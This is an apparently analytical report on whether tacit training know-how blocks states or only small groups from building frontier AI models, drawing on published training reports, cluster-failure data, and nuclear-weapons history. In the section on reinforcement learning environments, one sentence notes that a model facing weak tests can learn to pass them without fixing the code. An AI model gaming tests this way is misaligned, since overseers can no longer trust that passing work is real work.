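# Does Frontier AI Training Know-How Stop States, or Only Small Groups?

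## Tacit knowledge and the making of a frontier model

Frontier AI training means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots and software agents. A frontier model matches or exceeds the best models existing at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. Few organisations have ever met it, partly because training takes enormous amounts of expensive computing power ("compute"). It also takes know-how, the skill and information that go into training a model well. Some of this know-how is published, some is kept as trade secrets, and some has never been written down. Researchers disagree about who is held back by a lack of it. Some think it holds back small groups but no determined state, some think it holds back almost nobody who has the chips, and others think most states lack the know-how too.

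Suppose two organisations have the same research papers, open code and number of chips, but only one has trained large models before. That one would be more likely to succeed in building a frontier model, and going through the work stage by stage helps show why.

### From raw text to a finished model

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training algorithm sets the weights by having the model make predictions from examples, then adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. Engineers call the measure of error the loss, and they watch its curve throughout the training run.

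Developers start by gathering text, images and audio from across the internet, then remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and balance the topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this work as potentially labour-intensive. It is also easy to get wrong. Training on scientific preprints can make small models worse, even though preprints look like ideal training data, because the writing is so specialised and narrow in style. Hugging Face, a company that builds open models, gives this example in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide to how it trained one of them. Its engineers rank data curation above every other influence on the result except how quickly a team can train one model after another.

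The team then does small test runs, called ablations. It trains a cheap model, changes one thing, such as a data source or a design detail, then trains again and compares the results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested some choices for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters (another word for weights), on a model with 3 billion. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will also hurt a large one, so the team can drop it, but a change that helps a small model may not help at full size. Someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to use the change in the main run.

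The main run is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then teaches that model to follow instructions, reason and act. People write or grade example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, for answers that a program confirms are correct. This stage needs less compute but a lot of labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the amount.

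Teams evaluate their models throughout development. A falling loss is a good sign, but loss alone is a poor measure of capability. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word is easier to predict, and it may be no more capable. So teams also test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and they have to check that the tests work.

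The inputs are therefore compute, data and people, in proportions that vary by stage. Hugging Face published an unusually full account of the compute used for SmolLM3, a model of 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. The main run took 384 chips for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Test runs, a restart and debugging took another 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as much again, even though the team had already trained several families of models. An organisation new to the work could easily budget for the main run and forget the rest.

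### Knowing more than one can tell

The usual definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge come from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), an article on how states acquire nuclear expertise. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so a document or a computer file can carry it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. People acquire it through practice and through contact with those who have it.

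The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who began *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example was riding a bicycle. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he explained that a cyclist travelling at speed v with an angle of imbalance α stays upright by steering towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. No learner can use this rule, even though it is correct. Polanyi also described medical students struggling for weeks to see anything in an X-ray of a lung, much as a new engineer struggles to read a loss curve.

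He also drew the stronger conclusion that explicit knowledge works only when someone can understand and apply it, and that this ability is itself tacit. A person can memorise a driving manual and still have to learn what its sentences refer to by driving. If he is right, the two organisations with the same papers do not have the same knowledge, because the experienced one learns more from them.

The best-known evidence on how much tacit knowledge matters in practice comes from lasers. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half that. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) followed the attempts of seven British laboratories to build their own. Nobody he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting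 or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Two of his respondents described failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the device.

In a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021), Collins described one thing the papers left out. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a capacitor and the top electrode but doesn't indicate that the wire's length matters. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance too high for the laser to fire. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

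Some builders copied the laser's short wires without knowing why they mattered. The article *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's later work, objects that this is hardly knowledge, since the builders had merely copied a feature. The objection has some force, and it points to a difference between lasers and software. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser and never got it to run, whereas code can be copied perfectly. A copied configuration file includes every setting, even those nobody understands, which ought to make at least part of training know-how easier to pass on than laser-building. This advantage shrinks if the new owner's chips, network or data differ from the ones the settings came from.

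The laser study is good evidence partly because money, the usual rival explanation, was not what stopped people. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and much of that was for items any laser laboratory already owned. But Collins said the field probably suited his thesis unusually well. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that one British and one French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Contact was the normal way to learn, but a capable group with time could perhaps do without it.

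A later case suggests how quickly personal contact can pass on tacit knowledge. For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals lose extremely little energy when they vibrate, and no Western laboratory could come close to their figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) recounts that a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and that a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week and returned for another in 1999. By the end of that last visit, the Glasgow team had its first result in the Russian range. They had learned a few tricks and, above all, the patience to keep varying the set-up for days, where earlier they would have accepted the first stable reading. A gap of two decades had closed after about three weeks of shared work. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay, and the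 Glasgow physicists were already experts. Still, people who can invite a practitioner can get past a barrier of this sort quite easily, even when it is very high for people who never meet one.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge apply to training

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later sorted the subject into three kinds, according to how strongly each resists being written down.

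Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest kind to make explicit. People could describe it but haven't, and Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it "tacit for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins thinks much of the laser builders' know-how was of this sort. Training surely involves a lot of it too. An engineer who has restarted dozens of crashed runs might never think to mention that the data has to resume exactly where it stopped.

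Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. It hardly applies to software, because training a model takes no manual skill, whereas a good deal of laboratory work does, including making biological weapons. The nearest equivalent in model training is a trained eye for curves and charts.

Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to make explicit. It belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by living in that community, as they pick up the rules of their language. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can do most of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable comes from the baker's community. Teams that train models make similar judgements about whether a model's answers are good enough, or whether a gain on a test is meaningful, using shared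 standards that they have mostly never stated.

Communal tacit knowledge is a narrower idea than tacit knowledge in general, though the two are easy to confuse. It is know-how spread across a team, so that no single member can take all of it with them. For example, one person understands the data, another the network, and a third the odd behaviour of the optimiser, and they know whom to ask. This matters a great deal to anyone hoping to acquire the know-how by hiring one or two people.

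### Secret, tacit or merely expensive

Collins classifies a secret as tacit knowledge for as long as its owner keeps it. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) focuses on this case because the border between tacit and explicit is unclear there. Grouping secrets with skills is a bad way to work out who can train a frontier model, because the two spread in different ways, though it may be reasonable for a sociologist.

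Secrecy is common. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, an interviewee from Ai2, a developer of open models, called pretraining and post-training methods "a very closely guarded secret". The study also found that useful contributions to pretraining come from small teams of experts because the work is technically complex. That complexity is a separate obstacle, which ending the secrecy would not remove.

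An algorithmic insight is a technique that materially improves AI systems. An example would be a secret six-line change to the optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the weights, that lets a run learn the same amount with less compute. Finding the change might take hundreds of test runs, but the code itself is not tacit knowledge. One email or one talkative ex-employee could reveal it, and anyone competent could then use it. Moonshot AI voluntarily disclosed an insight of this kind, MuonClip, the optimiser behind Kimi K2.

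The ability to recognize an abnormal loss curve is tacit knowledge that nobody needs to keep secret. An engineer who has it may be glad to explain it, and published curves are easy to find. But a thief who copied all of a company's files would get only the parts that someone had turned into written rules or automatic alarms. Engineers learn the rest by watching many training runs, ideally alongside someone who has watched more. Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Each run uses compute, so the skill is also expensive to learn.

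Suppliers advertise the chips for a billion-dollar cluster, so a buyer with the money can order them without secret knowledge or an apprenticeship, unless a government forbids the sale. Keeping the cluster running for three months takes know-how that does not come with the purchase.

The three obstacles tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects. When a group of ten people fails to produce a frontier model, the failure is almost no evidence about tacit knowledge, because the cost of the compute would have stopped them anyway. The laser study avoids this problem because its lasers were cheap. Nobody can run the same test on frontier models, because only rich organisations get far enough to find out whether they lack the skill. Better evidence comes from organisations that had the money and the chips and still did badly, and from small teams that did surprisingly well with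 few resources.

### Who is trying, and what they are trying to reach

Know-how may stop one kind of organisation and not another, so it helps to fix the types.

| Actor | Who belongs here | Main ways to get missing know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Strong states | The United States and China, which have leading developers, large numbers of chips and capable intelligence services | Enlist domestic firms, recruit, spy |
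| Other states | All other governments, from rich ones with some chips and researchers to those with neither | Recruit abroad, send students out, make deals with foreign firms |
| Large firms | Companies that can pay for a frontier-scale cluster and the staff to run it | Hire from rivals, learn from their own runs |
| Small lawful teams | Start-ups, university groups and nonprofits without that kind of money | Hire openly, rent chips, ask other researchers |
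| Criminal groups | Organisations that have to hide their purpose from police, suppliers and most recruits | Recruit covertly, steal, use what is public |

Would-be developers of frontier models differ in more than money. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing people who might misuse AI models, which can also be used to describe developers: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A start-up and a criminal group could have the same skill and budget but differ in how they can fill gaps in their knowledge. When an exceptionally detailed article on building a laser appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, one American laboratory's first step was to telephone its authors. A start-up can make that kind of call openly, but a criminal group would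 have to hide its identity or purpose.

The difficulty of building a model depends as much on the target as on who is trying to reach it. Reaching the frontier means catching up with a standard that keeps moving, which takes some methods that only the leaders have. Reaching a fixed level later, such as that of the best models of 2026, is easier. Collins lists several ways in which a difficult technique becomes routine: practitioners meet and tell one another what had not been obvious, science explains what they had been doing without realizing it, the skill spreads through the community while still tacit, and eventually someone sells a ready-to-use version. Followers also know that the technique can work. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe in it without having heard that it worked, and added, "Once you know it will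 go you can do it."

Training has moved the same way. Hugging Face estimates that, with enough compute, pretraining a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, now probably takes only two or three people. The estimate leaves out most post-training. It also comes from veterans, who presumably have people like themselves in mind, so it probably doesn't apply to beginners.

The lag between frontier models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, is a rough measure of how long a given level of capability stays out of public reach. Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the frontier by six months to a year, and adds that in some domains they already seem to match or surpass closed models. Someone who only wants to use a model with that capability can download it once it is released openly, and needs no training know-how. The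 short lag is weaker evidence about who could have trained the model, because the leading open-model developers are experienced teams with a great deal of compute.

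## What training teams learn by doing that papers leave out

A few experienced teams have published what went wrong in their training runs as well as what worked. Their accounts are detailed about broken hardware, but they are vague about data and contain very little on reinforcement learning. The evidence is therefore best for the parts most like ordinary engineering, though the other parts may be just as hard.

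### Keeping the cluster running

In most large runs, each chip processes its share of the data, the chips pool their results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so one dead chip stops the whole run. Engineers save copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a failure, but they still lose whatever the cluster computed after the last save.

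*OPT* (2022), Meta's report on an early open model with 175 billion parameters, shows how much manual work it used to take to keep a large training run going. During two months of training on 992 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Each time, engineers paused the run and tested machines until they found the bad ones. Meta also released the team's logbook, which developers rarely do.

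Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of that run, of which 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. People had to step in significantly only three times because software handled the rest, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

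These figures allow a rough calculation of how the problem grows with the number of chips. Over 54 days, or 1,296 hours, an unexpected interruption came about every 3.1 hours. If every chip fails at the same constant rate, independently of the others, and any failure stops the run, then ten times as many chips means a tenth of the time between interruptions. If each interruption also takes up 20 minutes at any scale, including the lost work, and chips fail only while training is running, then the share of time lost is r/(T + r), where T is the running time between interruptions and r is the time lost to each one.

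| Chips | Running time between interruptions | Chip-hours lost each time | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50 hours | 340 | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5,500 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 33,000 | 40% |

The middle row roughly agrees with Meta's figure for effective training time, so 20 minutes lost per interruption is a fair guess for Meta's team. At 100,000 chips, eight or nine such interruptions would waste as much chip time as the main training run of SmolLM3, Hugging Face's small model, used.

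Proportional scaling has held up well in practice. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two Meta clusters over 11 months, found that the time between failures shrank roughly as predicted for jobs of more than 32 chips. The assumption of a constant failure rate holds up less well. On one of the clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days within a year, and the main cause was at different times a driver bug, a new health check and a few bad network links. Jobs on 1,024 chips failed every 7.9 hours, compared with 50 hours in the table. Failure rates also depend on the type of chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites a production study in which H100 chips had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as the older A100s.

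Meta has since faced the situation in the bottom row of the table. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 minutes from one failure to the next on a cluster of that size. Even after heavy engineering work, recovery took 10 of those minutes, which left 8 for training, or 44%. (The paper counts recovery as part of the 18 minutes. Counted that way, the bottom row of the table would show a loss of about two-thirds.) Meta had lost only 3–5% of its time on 32,000 chips. Recovery had become slower because setting up the network connections between chips took about 200 seconds on 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000. Meta divided the cluster into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the broken chip has to restart while the others continue. This raised effective training time to 80%.

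Practice on a small cluster teaches little of this. At Llama 3's failure rate, a team with 64 chips would see about one failure a month. Someone could restart the job the next morning, so a more sophisticated fix wouldn't be worth building. Habits that are harmless on hundreds of chips can also ruin a run on 100,000. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a Korean run on about 500 chips that saved its state roughly every two hours and failed every 56 hours. If it had failed every half hour, it would hardly ever have reached the next save.

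Some faults appear only on large clusters. In the same Korean run, loading the data at start-up should have taken minutes. It worked fine in tests on two to four machines, but with 60 machines it took more than eight hours. The training program was meant to read large blocks of data in order, but the storage system received many small, scattered reads, which overwhelmed the part that keeps track of files. Neither the application logs nor the storage measurements were enough to explain the delay. Staff from several of the five companies involved had to line up their data on one timeline, and they then got start-up below eight minutes.

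A team can still practice for failures by causing them deliberately. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures across dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of chips, to test a tool that finds the faulty machine. The tool picked the right one in 97.8% of cases. A team with a modest cluster could copy that exercise, but it would have to know which failures to imitate.

### Splitting a model across chips

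A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work among many. They can give each chip different data, different layers, or a slice of every layer, and they usually combine several of these methods. The methods and much of the fine detail are public. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, explains how the company's engineers split long documents across chips, including what each chip sends to its neighbour.

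A faulty implementation may still train a model. The best account of this comes from Hugging Face's work on SmolLM3. For two days and about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the loss fell and the test scores rose. But when the team compared the scores with those of its previous model at the same stage, it found that the new model, with 3 billion parameters, was doing worse than the old one, with 1.7 billion.

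The engineers had already tested the changes to the design and the data, so they suspected the training software. The old model fitted on a single chip, whereas the new one used tensor parallelism, which slices each layer across chips. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the slicing, and the sliced version performed worse. Every chip in a group had been given the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights, so slices that should have started out different were correlated. The team found the fix, a couple of lines of code, within a day of noticing the gap. It then discarded the trillion tokens of training and started again.

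Anyone can now copy the fix, but the team noticed the problem because it had kept the intermediate checkpoints from a similar earlier model. Without them, a newcomer would have seen a healthy loss curve and ended up with a mediocre model that cost nearly twice as much as it should have. Hugging Face advises teams that have no earlier model to ask other open developers for intermediate checkpoints. That would help at small sizes, but nobody publishes these checkpoints for frontier models.

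Experience also helped with an earlier fault in the same run. After the team replaced the program that feeds data to the chips, the loss curve became noisier, which reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug from a few years before. They checked and found that the new program read each document from start to finish, so one long, bad file of code could fill a whole batch.

Larger companies have the same kind of trouble. While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, a rare bug in a routine that adds up numbers produced wrong results without an error message. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the bug took extensive debugging to isolate.

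### Choosing and mixing data

Developers seem most guarded about data. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rate, the batch size and dozens of other settings exactly, but it describes the training data, more than 32 trillion tokens, only with a short list of categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, with no proportions. A reader could copy every setting and still not know what to train the model on. Meta reports that during Llama 3's training run it added more non-English text and more mathematics and cut sources that had turned out to be poor, but it does not give the amounts.

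Hugging Face does publish the proportions of its training data, and its account of how it chose them suggests that a published recipe is only a starting point. Earlier research had recommended making a quarter of the data code to improve general reasoning. When the team tried that, scores on English tests fell markedly. It settled on 10% because it wanted a model that could write code, though that share didn't improve the English scores either. It limited mathematics to 3% partly because it had only 54 billion tokens of mathematical text, and a larger share would have meant repeating that text more than five times.

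Hugging Face had also tried automatic methods for choosing the data mixture in past projects, but these tended to give more weight to whatever data was most plentiful, and they did no better than careful manual tests. Manual tests on a small model can give the wrong answer, because it may do poorly with many languages that a larger model would learn easily. So the team ran its main data tests on the full 3-billion-parameter model, with shorter runs. Testing at full size is expensive, and it would cost far more for a model with a trillion parameters.

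The right mixture can also change during a run. When the previous model, SmolLM2, fell behind in mathematics and code, the team built new datasets and added them partway through. The team prefers to save small, high-quality sources for the end, when they have the most effect, but has found no universal rule for when to change the mixture.

### Loss spikes and how teams treat them

Sometimes the loss suddenly jumps. It may settle by itself, or the run may diverge, meaning that the model keeps getting worse until the numbers overflow. When its run diverged, the OPT team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. Llama 3, which has a fairly conventional design, had few of these jumps and didn't need this fix.

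The problem has returned with newer designs. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small sub-networks, called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes "notable instability challenges" during training. Going back to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. The engineers noticed that spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make these values worse.

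DeepSeek published two remedies, though it said it doesn't fully understand why they work. One is to choose the experts using a slightly older copy of the weights, which breaks the feedback between the router and the rest of the model. This slows training by about 20%, so software switches it on only after a spike and turns it off again later. The other is to clamp some values inside the network, for example to between −10 and 10. Other developers can copy both remedies, as some laser builders copied the short wires, but a team with a different design can't be sure either will help.

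The Muon optimiser has a similar history. Models learn faster with it than with the usual optimiser, but training can become unstable. Moonshot AI's published remedy, MuonClip, has not settled the matter, and *Musec* (2026) proposes another form of clipping to keep Muon-type training stable. Better monitoring may help as much as better remedies. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another mixture-of-experts model, shows a single spike in the whole run and credits a monitoring system that tracked individual experts. The choice of display can also matter. The team behind Falcon-180B found that many web-based monitoring tools plot only a sample of the measurements, which can hide spikes, so it set up its own viewers (*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, 2023).

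### Predicting a large run from small ones

Nobody can afford to try out a frontier run several times, so developers extrapolate from smaller ones. They train a series of small models and fit a curve, called a scaling law, of how the loss falls as compute grows. The general method is public, and so is μP, a technique for setting up a model so that the best learning rate for a small version remains the best for a wider one.

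A small test may not show which things will change at a larger scale. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) gives several examples from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that trains models on its Aurora supercomputer. In a test with small batches, a new optimiser called mano reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW. With batches eight times larger, AdamW reached the lower loss, because mano's learning rate no longer suited the batch size.

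Argonne's largest attempt, a model with 80 billion parameters, went worse. The team first ran short tests to find a safe learning rate for each optimiser. The real runs then collapsed almost at once, with mano failing at step 5, AdamW at step 9 and a third optimiser, SophiaG, at step 14. Mano failed first although its safe range had looked the widest in the tests. Because all three failed in the same way, Foreman blames the use of a low-precision number format in a model that wide, and he recommends a slower start and tighter limits on each update. In August 2026 he still listed the 80-billion-parameter run as failed, while two runs with 2 billion parameters were complete and two with 20 billion were under way.

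So an organisation with plenty of computing power and skilled staff still got stuck. But missing know-how may not have been the only reason. The team had to adapt software for Aurora's Intel chips, and the laboratory shares the machine with other scientific work.

Hugging Face's trial runs missed a fault in the team's data-feeding program, which built an index that grew with the planned number of training steps. The trial runs had few planned steps, so they showed no obvious problem, but the real run slowed down within hours. A brief test set to the full number of steps would have revealed the fault, but the team had no reason to expect that number to affect speed. The engineers first suspected the hardware, and they found and fixed a separate storage problem, but the slowdowns continued. They found the cause by going back to a single machine and changing one thing at a time.

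The know-how that companies hold back is mostly the results of failed experiments, which would save a follower a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that most of AI developers' compute spending goes to experiments. Two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can study what the leaders have released. Some of that spending must go to new ideas rather than to recovering missing know-how, but it suggests that developers still have a good deal to learn after reading about a method.

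### Building environments for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with a program that lets the model act and scores the result. For a coding task, it might contain broken code, a place to run it and a set of tests. If the tests are weak, the model can learn to pass them without fixing the code. The tasks also have to be hard enough to teach the model something, but not so hard that it never succeeds.

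There is little public evidence on how companies build good reinforcement learning environments. The Llama 3 report is detailed, but it dates from before these environments became central. Meta mostly trained that model on people's preferences between answers, using a method that needed less compute than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argues that followers can't avoid building environments just by training on a stronger model's outputs. It relies on researcher Nathan Lambert's point that broad reasoning ability typically requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself, so a follower would probably still have to build the environments and the systems that run them.

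The older records suggest that automatic scores need a lot of checking. Meta used two automatic judges to select training examples for Llama 3, and they often disagreed. Its early data also contained too many emojis and apologies. At Hugging Face, a bug deleted every system message, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, from the post-training data. The team discovered this by chatting with the model. Experienced teams know to look at the outputs as well as the scores, but that advice is easy to write down. There is too little public evidence to tell whether the skill of designing good environments is deeply tacit or merely secret.

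### How know-how turns into tools

Restarting a broken run is the clearest example of teams turning what they learned from experience into software. Meta needed at least 35 manual restarts for OPT but only three significant interventions for Llama 3, which used more than 16 times as many chips. The number of interventions per chip per day of training fell more than a hundredfold, though the two reports may not count interventions the same way.

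Much of this software is now free. Foreman has released three layers of tools. A watchdog kills a job that has printed nothing for a set time, a second program replaces the suspect machine with a spare, and a third puts the job back in the queue if everything else fails. On a Friday night in May 2026, a run at Argonne stopped after step 37 with no error message. The software waited 30 minutes, ended the job, replaced a suspect machine and restarted training with nobody present. The watchdog checks for missing output because a hung job still looks alive to the operating system, which users of the tool no longer have to learn from experience.

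Other tools go further. The developers of PyTorch, the most widely used open framework for training, demonstrated an add-on that kept a run going through 1,200 failures without checkpoints. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's in-house system kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips doing useful training 97% of the time, despite more than 38,000 failures that produced an explicit error and nearly 6,000 that did not.

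However, automation has spread unevenly. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a brand-new cluster where the team had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. Simple retries also fix only temporary faults. In the Korean run, Lablup counted 12 series of automatic retries, of which four restarted training. One series failed 30 times in a row. In another case, retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the software licences after replacing some hardware. When automatic recovery worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, against 3.3 hours for manual recovery, but the comparison is weak because it includes only four automatic recoveries.

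Open frameworks contain years of work on splitting models across chips and saving checkpoints. Moonshot AI used one of them, Megatron-LM, to train Kimi K2. Megatron-LM has about 93,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face rates it as hard for beginners. The newer TorchTitan has about 7,000 lines. Published recipes are easier to use than either framework, but they cover much smaller models. NVIDIA's *Pretrain Megatron Core Datasets with NeMo AutoModel* describes a complete pretraining run for a model with 124 million parameters, roughly a thirteen-thousandth the size of the largest DeepSeek-V4.

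Cloud providers sell some of the remaining expertise, since customers who rent a managed cluster also benefit from its operators' experience. For example, AWS's *Model Parallel Troubleshooting* tells customers that a certain memory error means a chip has gone bad, and invites them to send the job's identifier to AWS support.

These tools help most with what somebody has already done. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people after its work on GPT-4.5. Tools can also contain mistakes. The faulty seed in SmolLM3 was in Hugging Face's framework, which the company had already used for other models. Software also changes quickly. Foreman merged outside updates into his training code 46 times in seven weeks, and any of them could have altered the results. He runs a 50-step test after each merge and accepts the update only if the numbers match exactly.

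### Where experienced people still matter

Faults that give no error message still take skilled people a lot of time to trace. On Meta's 32,000-chip run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous, and the engineers used their position in the model to find the machine that held them. Meta then wrote a tool that repeats the same training on a machine and looks for differences, so its next team will find such faults more easily. Teams elsewhere can read about the method but would have to build their own version of the tool.

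Symptoms often point to the wrong cause. One common error means that chips have waited too long for one another. A single chip that is still loading data can cause it, though an engineer might naturally blame the network. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* recommends working through the possible causes and ruling them out. More monitoring doesn't necessarily remove the need for judgement. Lablup searched 751 measurements for warning signs before ten hardware failures and found no single measurement that gave warning of every type of failure. The operators acted on their own suspicions about slow machines, keeping them out of the main run by giving them small jobs. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

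Experienced people also seem hard to replace in deciding what to test, since no team can test everything. Followers can avoid many of these decisions by starting from a design that already works, as Moonshot AI did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. They then benefit from experiments they never ran. Each change to the design, data or cluster size takes them further from what those experiments covered, and a team trying to pass the leaders has to make such changes.

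## The view that know-how stops small groups but not states

If engineers who have been through large training runs are hard to replace, whoever can bring enough of them together has an advantage. States can do this more easily than small groups, so a lack of know-how might keep small groups from training frontier models while only delaying states. The argument has four premises:

- Training a frontier model takes knowledge that papers, code and files don't carry.
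- People hold this knowledge, and much of it belongs to whole teams.
- A state can gather such people, protect them and pay for years of failure.
- A small group can't, least of all a criminal one that has to hide.

Proponents of this view can accept that outsiders could eventually work out the missing knowledge themselves, because doing so would still take many people, many failed attempts and several years in which nobody shuts the project down. Money alone doesn't buy all of this. A drug cartel might afford a lot of computing power, but it can't advertise for engineers or send them to conferences. A government laboratory can do both, unless it wants to keep the project secret.

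Most of the evidence comes from nuclear and biological weapons, because scholars have studied for decades how those skills spread.

### What bomb designers said about their work

The best-known study is by MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), who also wrote the usual definitions of tacit and explicit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines*.

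By the 1980s bomb design had become fairly routine. Designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they said they still needed judgement to know which results to trust. A new designer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another tried to write down everything he knew in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

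The designers also relied on each other's judgement. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues, and no design went into production without extensive review. A country that hired one of the fifty would have gained a good designer without the colleagues who caught his mistakes.

Many in the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to say that computers couldn't replace experience gained from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that laboratory staff who supported a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have wanted to. A harder problem is that most interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and simpler weapons tolerate more error. Similarly, what engineers at leading AI companies say about their newest models may not apply to a team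 trying to reproduce models from two years ago.

### Copying a bomb with the plans in hand

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

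Later programmes started with many of the answers. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team decided that copying it was the safest course. Even with Stalin's full support, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. When the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, named 70 people he wanted for the design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

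Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. But they had not seen every part of the work, and they often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. An early plan for the British research centre called for fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and what was meant to be a copy of the American bomb had become a different design.

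MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier team existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little |
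| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

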